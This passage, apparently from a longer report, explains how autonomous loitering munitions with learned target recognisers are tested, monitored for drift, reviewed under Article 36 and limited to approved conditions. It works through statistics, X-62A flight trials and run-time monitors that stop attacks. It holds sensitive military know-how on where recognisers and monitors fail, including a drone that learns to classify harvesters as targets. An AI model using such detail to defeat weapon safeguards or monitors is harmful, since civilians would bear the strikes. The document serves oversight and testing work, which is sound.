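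The logarithms stop the program from relying on very unlikely conditions. One flash of glare with a probability of one in a million contributes −13.8 to the score. Three moderate disturbances with a probability of one in 20 each contribute 3 × ln(1/20) = −9.0. If both end in a strike on the harvester, the program selects the three moderate disturbances, which together are 125 times as likely. Engineers get a specific, fairly plausible sequence of events that they can replay and try to prevent.

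A lawyer can use a program that searches simulations for failures to learn which circumstances to name in a restriction, but needs a different method to learn how common those failures are. If the search finds 40 wrong strikes in 1,000 runs, that does not mean the munition has a 4% failure rate, because the program looks for conditions that make it fail. A better search program might have found 400. Finding none would not show that the munition is safe either, since the program may have kept testing variations of one unproductive scenario.

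### Estimating the rate of a rare failure

Importance sampling estimates a small failure probability by simulating hard cases more often than they occur and then correcting for having done so. Let f(x) be the probability of conditions x in real use, and q(x) the probability with which the testers choose to simulate them. After N runs, the estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ I(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ),

where I(xᵢ) is 1 if run i fails and 0 if it does not. The ratio f/q is the weight of the run. A condition simulated 500 times as often as it occurs counts for 1/500 as much. The estimate is right on average as long as the testers give every condition that can cause a failure some chance of being drawn.

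Suppose the munition encounters a metal roof in low sun on one flight in 1,000 and dives on the roof in 20% of those flights. These figures are invented, and the example assumes for now that the munition never fails in any other way. The true failure probability is then 0.001 × 0.20 = 0.0002 per flight. In 10,000 ordinary simulated flights, the testers would expect two failures, but they would have a 14% chance of seeing none.

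Now they simulate the roof in half of the 10,000 runs. Each of those runs has a weight of 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002. They would expect 1,000 failures in 5,000 runs, which gives

1,000 × 0.002 / 10,000 = 0.0002.

The standard error is about 3% of the estimate, compared with about 70% for the ordinary simulation. Ordinary simulation would need roughly 5.6 million runs to be as precise.

Testers can reuse the same runs for another location. If metal roofs in low sun are ten times as common there, the weight becomes 0.02 and the estimate 0.002. This assumes that the munition still dives on 20% of those roofs.

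The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the testers misjudge which cases are hard. The 5,000 runs without the roof each have a weight of about 2, so a single failure among them would double the estimate. Suppose the munition also makes an unrelated mistake on one flight in 10,000. The true failure probability is then about 0.0003, but there is a 61% chance that none of those 5,000 runs would include the mistake. The testers would then report 0.0002 with a misleadingly small standard error. Adaptive stress testing can help by finding other hard cases before the testers choose q.

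The estimate also depends on f, which someone has to supply. An enemy can deliberately change f, for example by parking tanks beside metal barns at dawn.

### Checking a simulator where there are no live data

Testers most need a simulator for conditions in which they have no live results, which are also the conditions in which they are least able to check it. If the army has flown the munition only over desert, it can validate the simulator for desert but will mainly want to use it for snow.

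Manual 5000.102 tells planners to collect live data so that they extrapolate as little as possible. Where they have no live data, they can vary the simulator's assumptions to see which ones affect the results, compare it with a more detailed model, or ask experts to review it. They must then report the results together with the limitations. The lack of live data may prevent the simulator's accreditation for those conditions.

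The Department of Defense also allows testers to extrapolate using physical laws. This works well for much of a weapon. Engineers who have measured how a fragment slows in air can calculate its path at an untested distance, because the same equation of motion applies. They have no comparable law for calculating a recogniser's outputs over snow from its outputs over sand.

Another suggestion is to validate each part of the simulator separately. A laboratory can measure how snow reflects light, astronomers can supply the angle of the sun, and engineers can test the camera on a bench. This should make the simulated image much more accurate, but the recogniser responds to the whole image, including details that none of these specialists checked.

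A recogniser that does well in simulation may be responding to artefacts, which are features that the simulation produces and the real world does not. Simulated tanks might have slightly sharper edges than anything else in the picture, though a person might still find the images realistic. A recogniser trained on those images could learn to look for sharp edges, score perfectly in the simulator, and miss real tanks.

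Testers can look for this by photographing real scenes, simulating the same scenes, and comparing the recogniser's answers pair by pair. Comparing average accuracy is not enough. The recogniser might get 90 of 100 real images right and 90 of the 100 simulated copies, but if the ten errors fall on different scenes in each set, testers cannot tell from the simulated failures which real scenes cause trouble. Even a good match on all 100 pairs applies only to similar scenes, so checking the simulator's snow scenes requires photographs of real snow.

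### Training on simulated radar images

US Air Force researchers built the SAMPLE dataset to study the difference between real and simulated radar images. It pairs real images of ten types of vehicle, from the older MSTAR collection, with images computed from digital models of the same types. The images in each pair match in vehicle configuration and viewing angle.

Inkawhich and colleagues, in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (2021), trained recognisers only on the computed images and tested them only on the real ones. Because differences between the two kinds of image made this difficult, they altered the training images, changed the models and training objective, and combined several models. They reached just over 95% accuracy, or nearly one error in 20. Modern methods trained on real MSTAR images make about one error in 100 under standard conditions, though the comparison is rough because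 the test images are not the same.

An accuracy of 95% from simulated training images is impressive, but SAMPLE is a favourable case because its builders knew exactly which vehicles they were copying and could correct the digital models to match. An army that wants to recognise an enemy's new tank may have only a few photographs. A developer who picks the best of many training methods by scoring each one on real images has also used real data, so the result would overstate what simulation alone can do.

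Learned controllers have similar problems with simulated flight. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a controller for a small aircraft, trained to intercept a target using data that arrived 40 to 50 times a second. Early flights supplied telemetry only 10 to 20 times a second and proved difficult. The researchers solved the problem by using a virtual target.

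Another difference arose because each simulated training engagement ended when the aircraft reached the target. In real flight the engagement continued, so the aircraft flew through the virtual target and then manoeuvred aggressively to get it back in view. The controller had not been trained on what happens after an interception. Approaches from behind the target also had an advantage in simulation, but in flight the direction of approach did not necessarily affect performance. Some behaviour carried over to flight, including an unwelcome tendency to swing the rudder back and forth.

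### An F-16 flown by learned controllers

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so software can fly it. An unusual amount of information is public about how its learned controllers moved from simulation to flight. In DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, several companies and a university laboratory trained controllers to dogfight, or fight another aircraft at close range. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* says its controllers practised millions of simulated dogfights a day against increasingly capable opponents. Before live flight, a controller had to score a kill in more than 90% of offensive matches and lose its own aircraft in fewer than 10% of defensive ones. It also had to work with real aircraft hardware on the ground.

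AI agents from DARPA's ACE program first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. According to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the opponents and weapons were simulated, and a safety pilot on board could take control. The aircraft's handling was also partly simulated. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out AI* (2023) reports that the X-62A uses software to imitate a standard F-16, which removes the small differences between individual F-16s. This makes tests easier to compare, but it removes a source of variation that an AI agent would face in service.

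In September 2023 the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. The safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights, which was good evidence that the controllers could fly near another aircraft without endangering it, at least within the rules of those tests. The dogfights were much weaker evidence about who would win, and Aerospace America reports that the Air Force and DARPA did not disclose how often the AI won.

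In TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, Shield AI's president says the company's fighter pilot software wins 99.9% of engagements, but doesn't say whether they took place in simulation or in real flight. Confirming that rate would take about 3,000 engagements without a loss. A simulator could run that many in a morning, but the X-62A had completed only 21 flights in the programme by September 2023.

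Those flights did not all test the same software either. Engineers reprogrammed the controllers nearly every day of testing and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of about 4,800 per flight. Aerospace America reports that they often made changes overnight and uploaded them while the aircraft was taxiing or already in the air. This was a great advantage for developers, but it would leave very few flights for estimating the reliability of any single version.

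DARPA said the first flights revealed "some differences" from simulation but no major issues. It did not describe the differences. In one example from Shield AI, pilots found the controller too aggressive when it closed in to fire its gun, and suggested a rule linking its closing speed to its distance from the opponent. Engineers added the rule to the training, and the company says precision and safety improved immediately. Millions more simulated dogfights would not have corrected the problem, because the simulator was rewarding an approach that experienced pilots considered poor.

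A later project, Have Remy, tried to prepare controllers for such differences by training them in simplified simulations whose conditions varied at random, in the hope that real conditions would fall within the range of variation. Aerospace America reports that in 2025 students at the Air Force Test Pilot School and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained dozens of controllers to evade missiles, moved the best through increasingly detailed simulators, and flew at least five of them on about six flights. The aircraft mostly flew as expected. Once, to go left, a controller banked right and pushed the nose down, which left the crew floating out of their seats.

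The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) quotes the company's claim that more than 100 test points demonstrated "robust sim-to-real transfer". If the testers divided 100 points evenly among five controllers, each would have had 20. The participants say that in some scenarios no manoeuvre could have avoided the missile, and that they wanted to know whether the training method carried over to a real aircraft. The flights could show whether it did, but because every missile was simulated, they could not show whether a real one would have behaved the same way.

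Targets and sensors have since become more realistic. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 paper, noted that the X-62A had no real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative opponents. In April 2026 the aircraft used a live infrared sensor to track a real T-38 jet. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 successful intercepts in eight flights but not the number of attempts. If there were only 27 attempts, with the same software and independent results, they would support a reliability of about 0.89 at 95% confidence against that sort of target in those conditions. That figure would not cover an enemy pilot, who would release flares, hide in cloud and try to shoot back.

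## Retesting and reviewing systems that change after approval

The X-62A's engineers rewrote its software almost daily, so a result from one flight did not necessarily apply to the controller used on the next. Weapons in service usually change more slowly, but the developer may still issue a new model, the battlefield may change while the model stays the same, or the weapon may keep learning after soldiers receive it. Any of these can lead to drift, which is a change in performance over time caused by a change in the inputs, the world or the system.

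### Which earlier evidence still holds

Suppose the maker of the example munition retrains the recogniser on pictures of snow and sends the army a new model. Earlier trials of the motor, fuze and warhead remain valid, provided the new model does not make the munition fly differently. The recogniser's earlier scores apply only to the old model, but testers can get new scores the same day by running the new model on the same test images, leaving out any that the maker used for retraining.

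Testers should retest a system even after small changes. DoD tells them to allow for the possibility that repeated training runs on identical data will produce different models, and to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model to run on different hardware.

If the model stays the same but the world changes, the old results still hold for the conditions in which testers obtained them. Rerunning the model on the stored images would be pointless because it would give the same answers. If only the mix of environments has changed, evaluators can reweight the old results to match the new mix. If the tanks look different, evaluators need new images. The correct answer for the same image can also change. For example, once an army starts driving captured enemy tanks, the recogniser should no longer treat every tank of that type as a target.

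The example munition destroys itself in its first attack, so it has little opportunity to learn in the field. A reusable drone with the same recogniser could adjust its values after every flight. If two identical drones spent a month over different valleys, they would end up with different models, and a trial of one would be weak evidence about the other. Earlier tests would cover only the model that both drones started with.

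It is also unclear what data such a drone would learn from, since nobody labels its images in combat. If it used its own targeting decisions as labels, striking a combine harvester it had mistaken for a tank would train it to classify harvesters as tanks.

### Regression testing

A regression test repeats earlier tests after a change to check whether anything that used to work has stopped working. The Department of Defense's *Software Developmental Test and Evaluation in DevSecOps Guidebook* (2025) lists regression testing separately for the build, release and delivery phases of a software project, and encourages automated testing.

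In ordinary software, engineers can often trace which functions a change affects and concentrate on those. Retraining may alter every adjustable value in a model, and the same values handle desert, towns and snow. Engineers who wanted to improve the munition only over snow might get this result (the figures are invented, and assume that a flight succeeds whenever the recogniser is right):

| Surroundings | Share of tests | Old model | New model |
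|---|---|---|---|
| Desert | 70% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Towns | 10% | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Forest | 10% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Snow | 10% | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Average | | 0.921 | 0.948 |

The new model has a higher average and performs much better over snow, but its failure rate over towns has risen from 5% to 15%. If the extra failures are attacks on delivery vans, the new model is worse where most of the civilians are. A programme that required only a higher average would still release it.

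Live flights would be a slow way to find the problem, because testers would need about 140 flights over towns with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Stored images make this much easier, because both models can process exactly the same scenes. Suppose testers use 400 images of towns. Both models are right on 330 and both are wrong on ten. Only the old model is right on 50, and only the new one is right on the other ten. If the models were equally good, the 60 disagreements would split roughly evenly. With independent images, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 50 to ten less than once in a million comparisons.

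Comparing the models image by image also reveals changes that do not appear in the scores. If the disagreements had split 30 to 30, the two models would have scored the same over towns, but the new one would have failed on 30 scenes that the old one handled correctly. Commanders who had learned the old model's weaknesses would have to learn new ones.

A strict release rule has a cost too. If testers compare the versions in 20 environments, and block the release whenever any one comparison shows a drop of a size that chance produces 5% of the time, they will block a harmless update

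1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

of the time. They can reduce this by repeating the suspicious comparisons on fresh images before deciding.

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires that any change made to an autonomous weapon after initial operational testing be tested to ensure that it has not degraded critical safety features. Testers must also look for new "operating states". A munition's states, for example, might be searching, tracking and diving. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation can order extra tests of each new or revised state. A change to the possible transitions between states may require another operational test of the whole system.

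That is a sensible way to classify changes to hand-written control software, but it does not fit the retrained recogniser well. With the new model, the weapon still searches, tracks and dives in the same order, but the set of objects that cause it to dive has changed. A tester who looked only for new states would therefore find none. The general duty to test every change still applies, though the amount of testing would depend on what people consider appropriate.

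### Detecting drift when nobody knows the right answer

Accuracy is hard to measure in combat because nobody may ever establish what the munition hit. Engineers can instead check whether recent images resemble the ones from training and testing. One way is to take a measurement such as brightness and calculate the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic,

D = maxₓ |F(x) − G(x)|.

Here F(x) is the share of the reference images with brightness x or lower, and G(x) is the same share for the recent images. D is the largest gap between the two shares at any brightness. It is 0 if the two collections have the same distribution of brightness, and 1 if their brightness ranges do not overlap.

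Chance alone produces some gap, so the monitor raises an alarm only when

D > c × √((m + n) / (m × n)),

where m and n are the numbers of images in the two collections. The value of c sets the false-alarm rate. For large samples, c = 1.36 gives a false alarm in 5% of tests when nothing has changed, and c = 1.95 gives one in 0.1% of tests.

Suppose the army has 10,000 reference images and receives one image from each of 100 flights a day. The images come from separate flights because those from a single flight would be nearly identical. The sensitive setting raises an alarm when D exceeds 0.14, and the strict setting when it exceeds 0.20. If engineers test once a day, the sensitive setting will give about 18 false alarms a year and the strict one about one every three years.

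As winter approaches, the images get darker and D reaches 0.18. The sensitive monitor raises an alarm but the strict one does not. Engineers could pool four days of images, 400 in total, which would lower the strict monitor's threshold to 0.10 and let it detect the change. By then, soldiers would have launched another 300 munitions. An army that wants few false alarms therefore has to accept missing smaller changes or detecting them later. Monitoring more features also increases the chance of false alarms. With 50 unrelated features, each monitored at the strict setting, there is each day about a 5% chance of at least one false alarm.

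An alarm shows only that the images have changed. Darker images, for example, may not make the recogniser less accurate. A more serious problem is that a dangerous change may not trigger an alarm. Captured tanks look the same as before, and a new kind of camouflage may barely affect the brightness of the whole image.

Engineers could also monitor the recogniser's output. If it suddenly detects far fewer tanks, the enemy may have found a disguise that works, or may simply have moved its tanks elsewhere. Someone has to look at some of the images to find out which. Jamming can stop the images from getting back, so the army would receive the fewest from some of the places where the enemy is working hardest to defeat the weapon.

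### What the Pentagon asks for after fielding

Under DoD Manual 5000.101, a programme's test strategy must include a monitoring plan to identify changes in the design or environment that may require more testing. It must also specify the measures that testers will evaluate again during service, as sensors, data and threats change.

The programme manager must state in advance which criteria will trigger new operational or live-fire tests. For the example munition, these might include a new camera or a drift alarm that persists for three days. This requirement is useful because it is easier to agree on a trigger before anyone has a deadline to meet. Test plans must also specify when and how often developers train the models, which regression tests will follow, and how the programme will track data and model versions.

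The DoD rules require test organisations to enable timely detection of data drift and to support measures such as automatic alerts, automatic disengagement, and reverting to an earlier version or a safer mode. They do not specify a drift statistic or a false-alarm rate, so two programmes could both comply even if one detected the darker winter images on the first day and the other took a week.

Returning to an earlier version works best when a new model has caused the problem. In the example above, it would restore the success rate over towns to 0.95, but would reduce the rate over snow from 0.85 to 0.50. It would not help against an enemy disguise that is new to both versions. For a drone that learns in the field, it would work only if someone had saved and tested a copy of the model beforehand.

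There is little public evidence about how well programmes follow these rules, which took effect only in December 2024. The nearest example is the AARGM-ER missile. Testers tracked changes to its software, but that is not evidence that anyone is monitoring a fielded recogniser for drift.

### Updates in hours and trials in days

In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, US Army officers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough argue that armies should be able to update autonomous weapons quickly, sometimes in hours. They use an example discussed at a May 2025 symposium on the law of future warfare, in which an enemy puts tyres on its tanks and an autonomous weapon stops recognising them. They also point to Ukraine, where each side's innovation soon leads the other to respond, and say that this pace generally strains American policy on weapons reviews.

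"Hours" is their judgement of what an army needs, and they do not measure how often Ukrainian developers update drone software. Testing can take much longer than that. Showing a reliability of 0.95 at 95% confidence takes 59 flights without a failure. Repeating this in four environments takes 236 flights, or about 12 days at 20 flights a day. If developers issued a new version every week (a rate assumed for illustration), soldiers would replace each version before its trials ended.

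Tests on stored images are fast enough to keep up with updates. A computer that processes ten images a second would get through 10,000 in about 17 minutes. So there is no good reason to skip the regression test for an urgent update, and the test would catch a fall in accuracy over towns, like the one in the table.

Stored images cannot be used to test whether the update recognises tanks with tyres on, because none of them contain such tanks. Suppose soldiers photograph 200 of these tanks, and the developers use 150 of the pictures for retraining and the other 50 for testing. If the new model is right on all 50, the result supports an accuracy of at least only about 0.94 at 95% confidence, and less if many of the pictures show the same few tanks. An army under attack might reasonably accept this, since the old model no longer recognises the tanks at all. But it should not accept the update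 without testing whether it increases attacks on vans.

### When a change requires a new legal review

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons and does not say when a changed weapon becomes new. Governments and experts have given several answers:

| Source of the rule | What calls for a new review |
|---|---|
| ICRC guide, 2006 | A modification that alters the weapon's function, or any later modification of a weapon that has passed its review |
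| United Kingdom, 2016 | Any change in the system's use or capability |
| Australia, 2024 | For autonomous weapons, review continues during service |
| US Department of Defense | Any modification of a weapon |
| US Army | A modification by soldiers that substantially changes the intended use or anticipated effects |
| *Tallinn Manual 2.0* | Significant changes, but not minor ones that leave the operational effects the same |

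Buchan quotes the ICRC, British and Australian positions, and McKee and Colclough describe the American ones. The *Tallinn Manual*, a study by legal experts of how international law applies to cyber operations, distinguishes between significant and minor changes. In the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025), Tobias Vestner and Nicolò Borgesano suggest using this distinction for AI systems too, but admit that the boundary is hard to define.

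Buchan thinks the law does not require continuous review, because a weapon becomes new only when someone materially changes it. He would require a review if a state modified defensive software so that it could pursue an enemy into the enemy's own networks, but not if engineers made a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel. He would also require a new review when a state's legal obligations change, even if the weapon has not. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) takes a broader view of changes to software. It treats a model update, retraining, or continued learning in the field as a reason to review again if it alters how the system behaves, because the system in use is no longer the one that lawyers approved.

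The retrained munition is a harder case than Buchan's examples, in which anyone can see what has changed. Its purpose, targets and warhead are the same, and its maker could honestly describe the update as improving its performance in snow. Under the Army's rule, the question is whether the anticipated effects have changed substantially, and they have if the munition now strikes more vans. But the lawyer can know this only if somebody has compared the old and new models over towns. The Pentagon's counter-drone memorandum allows another safety review after a material change that creates a new risk, and identifying such a change requires the same kind of evidence.

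A workable rule would put every new model through the regression test automatically. The lawyer would review the weapon again only if wrong strikes had increased in any environment where soldiers may use it, or if the update was meant for a new target or place. This would spare her from reviewing dozens of harmless updates, but she would still have to decide how large an increase would matter.

Rules about modifications work less well when the battlefield changes around an unmodified weapon. The ICRC guide partly fills this gap by recommending a new review when there is new evidence about performance, which could include a confirmed drift alarm. The Department of Defense also requires commanders to use autonomous weapons in a manner consistent with their testing and approval. Commanders who have this duty can see that the battlefield has changed, but they may not know whether the change affects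 the recogniser's performance.

One legal office at US Army headquarters conducts the Army's reviews. McKee and Colclough call this a single point of failure that cannot keep pace with innovation at the front. They suggest that lawyers serving with units could conduct preliminary reviews, or that headquarters could approve a basic system and let lawyers in the theatre of war review later modifications. They also propose a fast-track board and a stricter definition of a substantial modification. They leave the Army to decide whether retraining a system on new enemy tactics should count as one.

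Vestner and Borgesano report that Germany already reviews cyber tools alongside the planning of each operation. A lawyer close to the operation knows more about the target and its surroundings, and can answer sooner. But Buchan warns that commanders and their legal advisers may lack the technical knowledge to review complex AI in the field. Local review would be more convincing if the lawyer received the results of the regression tests with each update, and if someone outside the unit had chosen the test images.

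### Reviewing a weapon that keeps learning

Some lawyers want reviews to continue throughout the life of a weapon that learns. The Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach*, by Damian Copeland, describes a three-stage review. The last stage monitors whether an autonomous weapon remains lawful while an armed force is using it.

An Article 36 review is meant to come before anyone uses the weapon, but a weapon that learns can change after the review. If a drone learns to attack harvesters in May and lawyers don't examine it until June, it may already have attacked farmers. Read strictly, the article would require reviewers to foresee, before the drone is fielded, everything legally important that it might learn. This is probably impossible for a complex system in combat.

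Repeated field reviews can solve this problem only if each one covers both how the weapon behaves now and everything it might reasonably learn before the next review. The more legal risk the learning carries, the more tightly engineers must limit it or the sooner the next review must come. If nobody can predict with enough confidence what the weapon might learn between reviews, a schedule of reviews does not satisfy the article.

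On this argument, some learning needs no new review. A drone that learns to aim slightly ahead of a moving tank is pursuing the same goal more efficiently, and if its learning cannot increase the danger to civilians, the earlier approval still covers it. But if the drone learns to attack tanks that are closer to civilians than the reviewers assumed, lawyers have to review that behaviour, even if the drone destroys more tanks as a result.

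This distinction is useful when engineers can set a numerical limit on how far learning changes the system. For example, they can prevent the drone's aim from shifting more than a few metres and test it at both extremes. A recogniser has no equivalent limit, because a small change in its values may make no difference to 1,000 objects and reverse its classification of the next. The reviewer would have to know how much worse the recogniser could become by the next review, and she has no good way to work that out with present methods.

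The number of weapons makes this harder. If 200 drones learn separately, reviewers have 200 models to examine, and 59 trials for each would come to 11,800 per round of reviews. Drones could automatically report changes to their models, which would help reviewers choose which models to examine, but reviewers would still have to determine whether a change is dangerous.

### Freezing, limiting or forbidding the learning

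The simplest alternative is to freeze the model before use. Drones would collect images in the field, but developers would retrain the model elsewhere, and the army would issue one tested version to every drone. Testers could compare that version with the previous one, and the army could withdraw it if it failed. Updates would take longer, particularly if jamming delayed the images. A drone that learned by itself might adapt to tyres covering tanks on its next flight, while the others waited for an update. But it would first need some way to confirm that the objects under the tyres were tanks. Otherwise, faster learning could just as easily introduce errors sooner.

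Reviewers could instead approve limits on the learning in advance. Each drone might carry a set of test images and reject any change that made its results worse in any environment. This would catch some dangerous changes before the next flight, but no set of images is complete, and some bad versions would pass by chance. Suppose a drone may keep a change if the new model mistakes no more than two of 100 harvesters for tanks. A model that mistakes 5% of harvesters for tanks would pass about 12% of the time. A drone that tests changes after every flight gets many chances to pass, so reviewers would have to approve the number of attempts as well as the pass mark.

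A ban on learning in the field would be easier to state and would keep copies of the same weapon from becoming different. But it would also forbid learning that made a weapon better at recognising civilians. Its drafters would have to decide what counts as learning, since most people would not object to a drone that updates its estimate of the wind.

Diplomats at the UN talks on autonomous weapons have discussed a narrower rule. *CCW Report Vol 14 No 1*, from the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, describes draft text meant to ensure that mission parameters cannot be "significantly" modified without human intervention. Some participants had concerns about that wording. Others wanted the text to require new training and technical support when developers modify AI systems.

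The word "parameters" may cause as much trouble as "significantly". Suppose an operator orders a drone to attack armoured vehicles in a certain valley for the next hour, and its recogniser then learns to classify harvesters as armoured vehicles. The order's area, time limit and target type are unchanged, so on a narrow reading the drone has not modified its mission's parameters. A rule meant to prevent this would have to cover the recogniser as well as the order.

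## Approving a weapon only for stated conditions

Officials may be able to show that a weapon works in some conditions even if they cannot show that it works in all of them. They can then give it a limited approval, which permits its use only in stated conditions. For the example munition, these might be open desert, daylight and armoured targets. Officials then don't need to know how the recogniser would behave over a village, provided that nobody launches the munition over one. Soldiers must therefore be able to tell which conditions they are in and keep to the approved ones.

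### From test results to limits

The *Rolling text* (2025) gives a fairly full list of possible limits. It is a draft by the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), where states discuss these weapons at the UN. Under the draft, states would limit the types of targets, the duration and geographical scope of an operation, and the number of attacks a weapon can carry out by itself, and would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter. The draft gives no values for these limits, so each state has to work them out, partly from test results.

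Limits on light and weather come most directly from tests. Suppose the munition did well in trials with the sun at least 8° above the horizon and badly at 4°. The 8° limit has to apply to the planned end of the flight, because the light can fade after launch. On a midwinter afternoon at 50° north, the sun sinks about four degrees in 40 minutes, so a munition launched with the sun just above 8° could still be searching when the light becomes too low for it.

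Limits on area reduce the risk even if the recogniser gets no better. Suppose farmland has one harvester for every 4 square kilometres, and the recogniser has a 5% chance of mistaking each one for a tank (both figures are invented). A munition that searches 12 square kilometres passes about three harvesters, and the chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.95³ = 14%.

If the munition searches only 4 square kilometres, the chance of a mistake is 5%. This figure assumes that mistakes are independent, but the recogniser may well misidentify three harvesters together if they are the same model in the same light. Searching a smaller area also makes the munition less likely to find any tanks.

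There is a legal as well as a technical reason to limit target types. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships. A civilian bus carrying soldiers is a military target only while it carries them, and it may return to civilian use before the weapon strikes. A tank is much less likely to change status while the weapon is in flight.

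Civilian presence is the hardest condition to turn into a limit. Trials can measure how often the recogniser confuses a lorry with a tank, but they can't predict how many lorries will be present where and when the weapon is used. The approval can require a recent reconnaissance flight, but someone must then decide how old the images may be.

The wording of the limits also determines whether the weapon may be used in places where nobody has tested it. "Do not use over snow" permits a launch over a coast where the munition has never flown, while "Use only over open desert" forbids it. If the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to use the weapon, as Buchan argues, the approval should list the conditions it permits. An army will find such a list more inconvenient, because every new place needs a new decision.

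According to a UN transcript, Mexico argued at the talks that legal reviews are necessary to identify the conditions for lawful use in advance. Those conditions then have to reach the operator, who will probably never see the review. They pass through a manual, a training course and an order, and someone may shorten them at each step. The GGE's 2025 draft calls for understandable interfaces, written guidance, and training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do.

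Software can enforce some of the limits, for example by preventing the munition from arming outside a mapped boundary or after a set time. An army has to ask for such features when it buys the weapon. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) lists a briefing on a study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) that treats procurement as the stage at which states specify how people and machines will interact. A ban on use in snow is harder to enforce this way because snow cover does not follow a fixed boundary.

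### How a run-time monitor works

A run-time monitor is a component that checks during use whether the system is still inside its operating envelope. It has to check a single flight in progress, whereas engineers looking for drift can examine a whole day's images.

The simplest monitors read instruments, such as a clock or a satellite-navigation receiver. These monitors are fairly dependable because the limit they check is a number, although an enemy can jam or falsify the navigation signal.

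A monitor for snow has to work from the image. One common method uses the recogniser's own internal values. Partway through its calculation, the model has reduced the image to a list of numbers called features. Developers record the features of many images from the approved conditions and calculate their mean μ and their covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. For a new image with features x, the monitor calculates

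d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

The result, d, is the Mahalanobis distance. With a single feature, it is the number of standard deviations from the mean. If desert images have an average brightness of 100 with a standard deviation of 10, an image with a brightness of 130 has a distance of 3. The monitor stops the attack if d exceeds a threshold. Developers might set this threshold so that 5% of images from approved conditions have a distance above it.

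A lower threshold stops more flights over snow but also more flights that should go ahead. Suppose the monitor's scores follow a normal distribution, and snow raises the average score by about 2.5 standard deviations without changing the spread. A threshold that wrongly stops 5% of approved flights then stops 80% of flights over snow. If a thin covering of snow raises the average only half as far, the same threshold stops about 35% of those flights. To stop 80% of them, developers would have to set a threshold that wrongly stops 34% of approved flights.

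Monitors that check for images unlike the training data generally detect large differences more easily than small ones, but a recogniser can fail on either. Checking the recogniser's confidence instead would be simpler but may be no better. The Air Force's experimental recogniser was about 90% confident when it was right only 25% of the time, so a monitor that stopped attacks below 85% confidence might have stopped very few of its errors.

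Measuring a monitor's error rates also takes trials. If it catches 40 of 50 test flights over snow, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 66% to 90%. Those flights don't measure its catch rate in fog or over coasts. Weapon makers rarely publish their test data, so outsiders have little basis for saying what error rate is typical in combat. The 80% and 5% in the following calculation are therefore assumptions.

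### The winter deployment with and without limits

In its winter deployment, the example munition succeeds in 71.8% of flights overall but only half of those over snow, which make up half the total. If the army forbids flights over snow and everyone obeys, the success rate among the remaining flights is

(0.1 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.90) / 0.5 = 0.936.

The army gives up half its engagements to get this.

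Suppose it uses a monitor instead. The monitor stops 80% of flights over snow and wrongly stops 5% of the others, regardless of whether each flight would have succeeded. Of all planned flights, 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.10 proceed over snow and 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475 proceed elsewhere, so 57.5% go ahead and 42.5% do not. The success rate among those that go ahead is

(0.10 × 0.50 + 0.475 × 0.936) / 0.575 = 0.86.

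For 1,000 planned flights, the results are:

| Rule | Stopped | Hits | Failures | Success rate of flights that proceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0 | 718 | 282 | 0.718 |
| No flights over snow | 500 | 468 | 32 | 0.936 |
| Monitor | 425 | 495 | 80 | 0.860 |

The monitor gives more hits than the ban, because some of the flights on which it fails to detect snow succeed, but it also gives two and a half times as many failures. Compared with no limit, it prevents about 202 failures and gives up about 223 hits, so it is worth using only if preventing a failure matters more than gaining about 1.1 hits. A commander would probably refuse that exchange if a failure meant only that the munition found nothing, but she should accept it if many of the failures were strikes on farmers.

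The result depends heavily on the assumption that the monitor is equally likely to stop flights that would fail and flights that would succeed. If it still stops 80% of snow flights, but stops 95% of those that would fail and 65% of those that would succeed, the success rate rises to about 0.93. If these two percentages are reversed, because the most dangerous scenes happen to look ordinary, the success rate falls to about 0.80. Testers therefore need to measure how often the monitor stops flights that would fail, as well as how often it stops flights over snow.

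A loitering munition may also get several chances to attack. If the monitor blocks an attack but lets the munition circle and try again, five independent passes over snow would give it a

1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

chance of getting through at least once. The passes would not really be independent, since the snow is the same each time, so the true figure would lie somewhere between 20% and 67%. Making the first stop final prevents this. But if the munition still makes five checks on each flight, and the false alarms are independent, up to 23% of approved flights would end early.

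Munitions stopped in flight can still be dangerous where they land. The GGE's draft calls for ways to deactivate a weapon in time, or mechanisms that make it destroy or disable itself. If the mechanism failed in 2% of cases, 425 stopped flights would leave eight or nine live warheads in the snow. The failures of M85 bomblets in Lebanon showed that a self-destruct device needs its own realistic trials.

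### Limits that nobody sees being crossed

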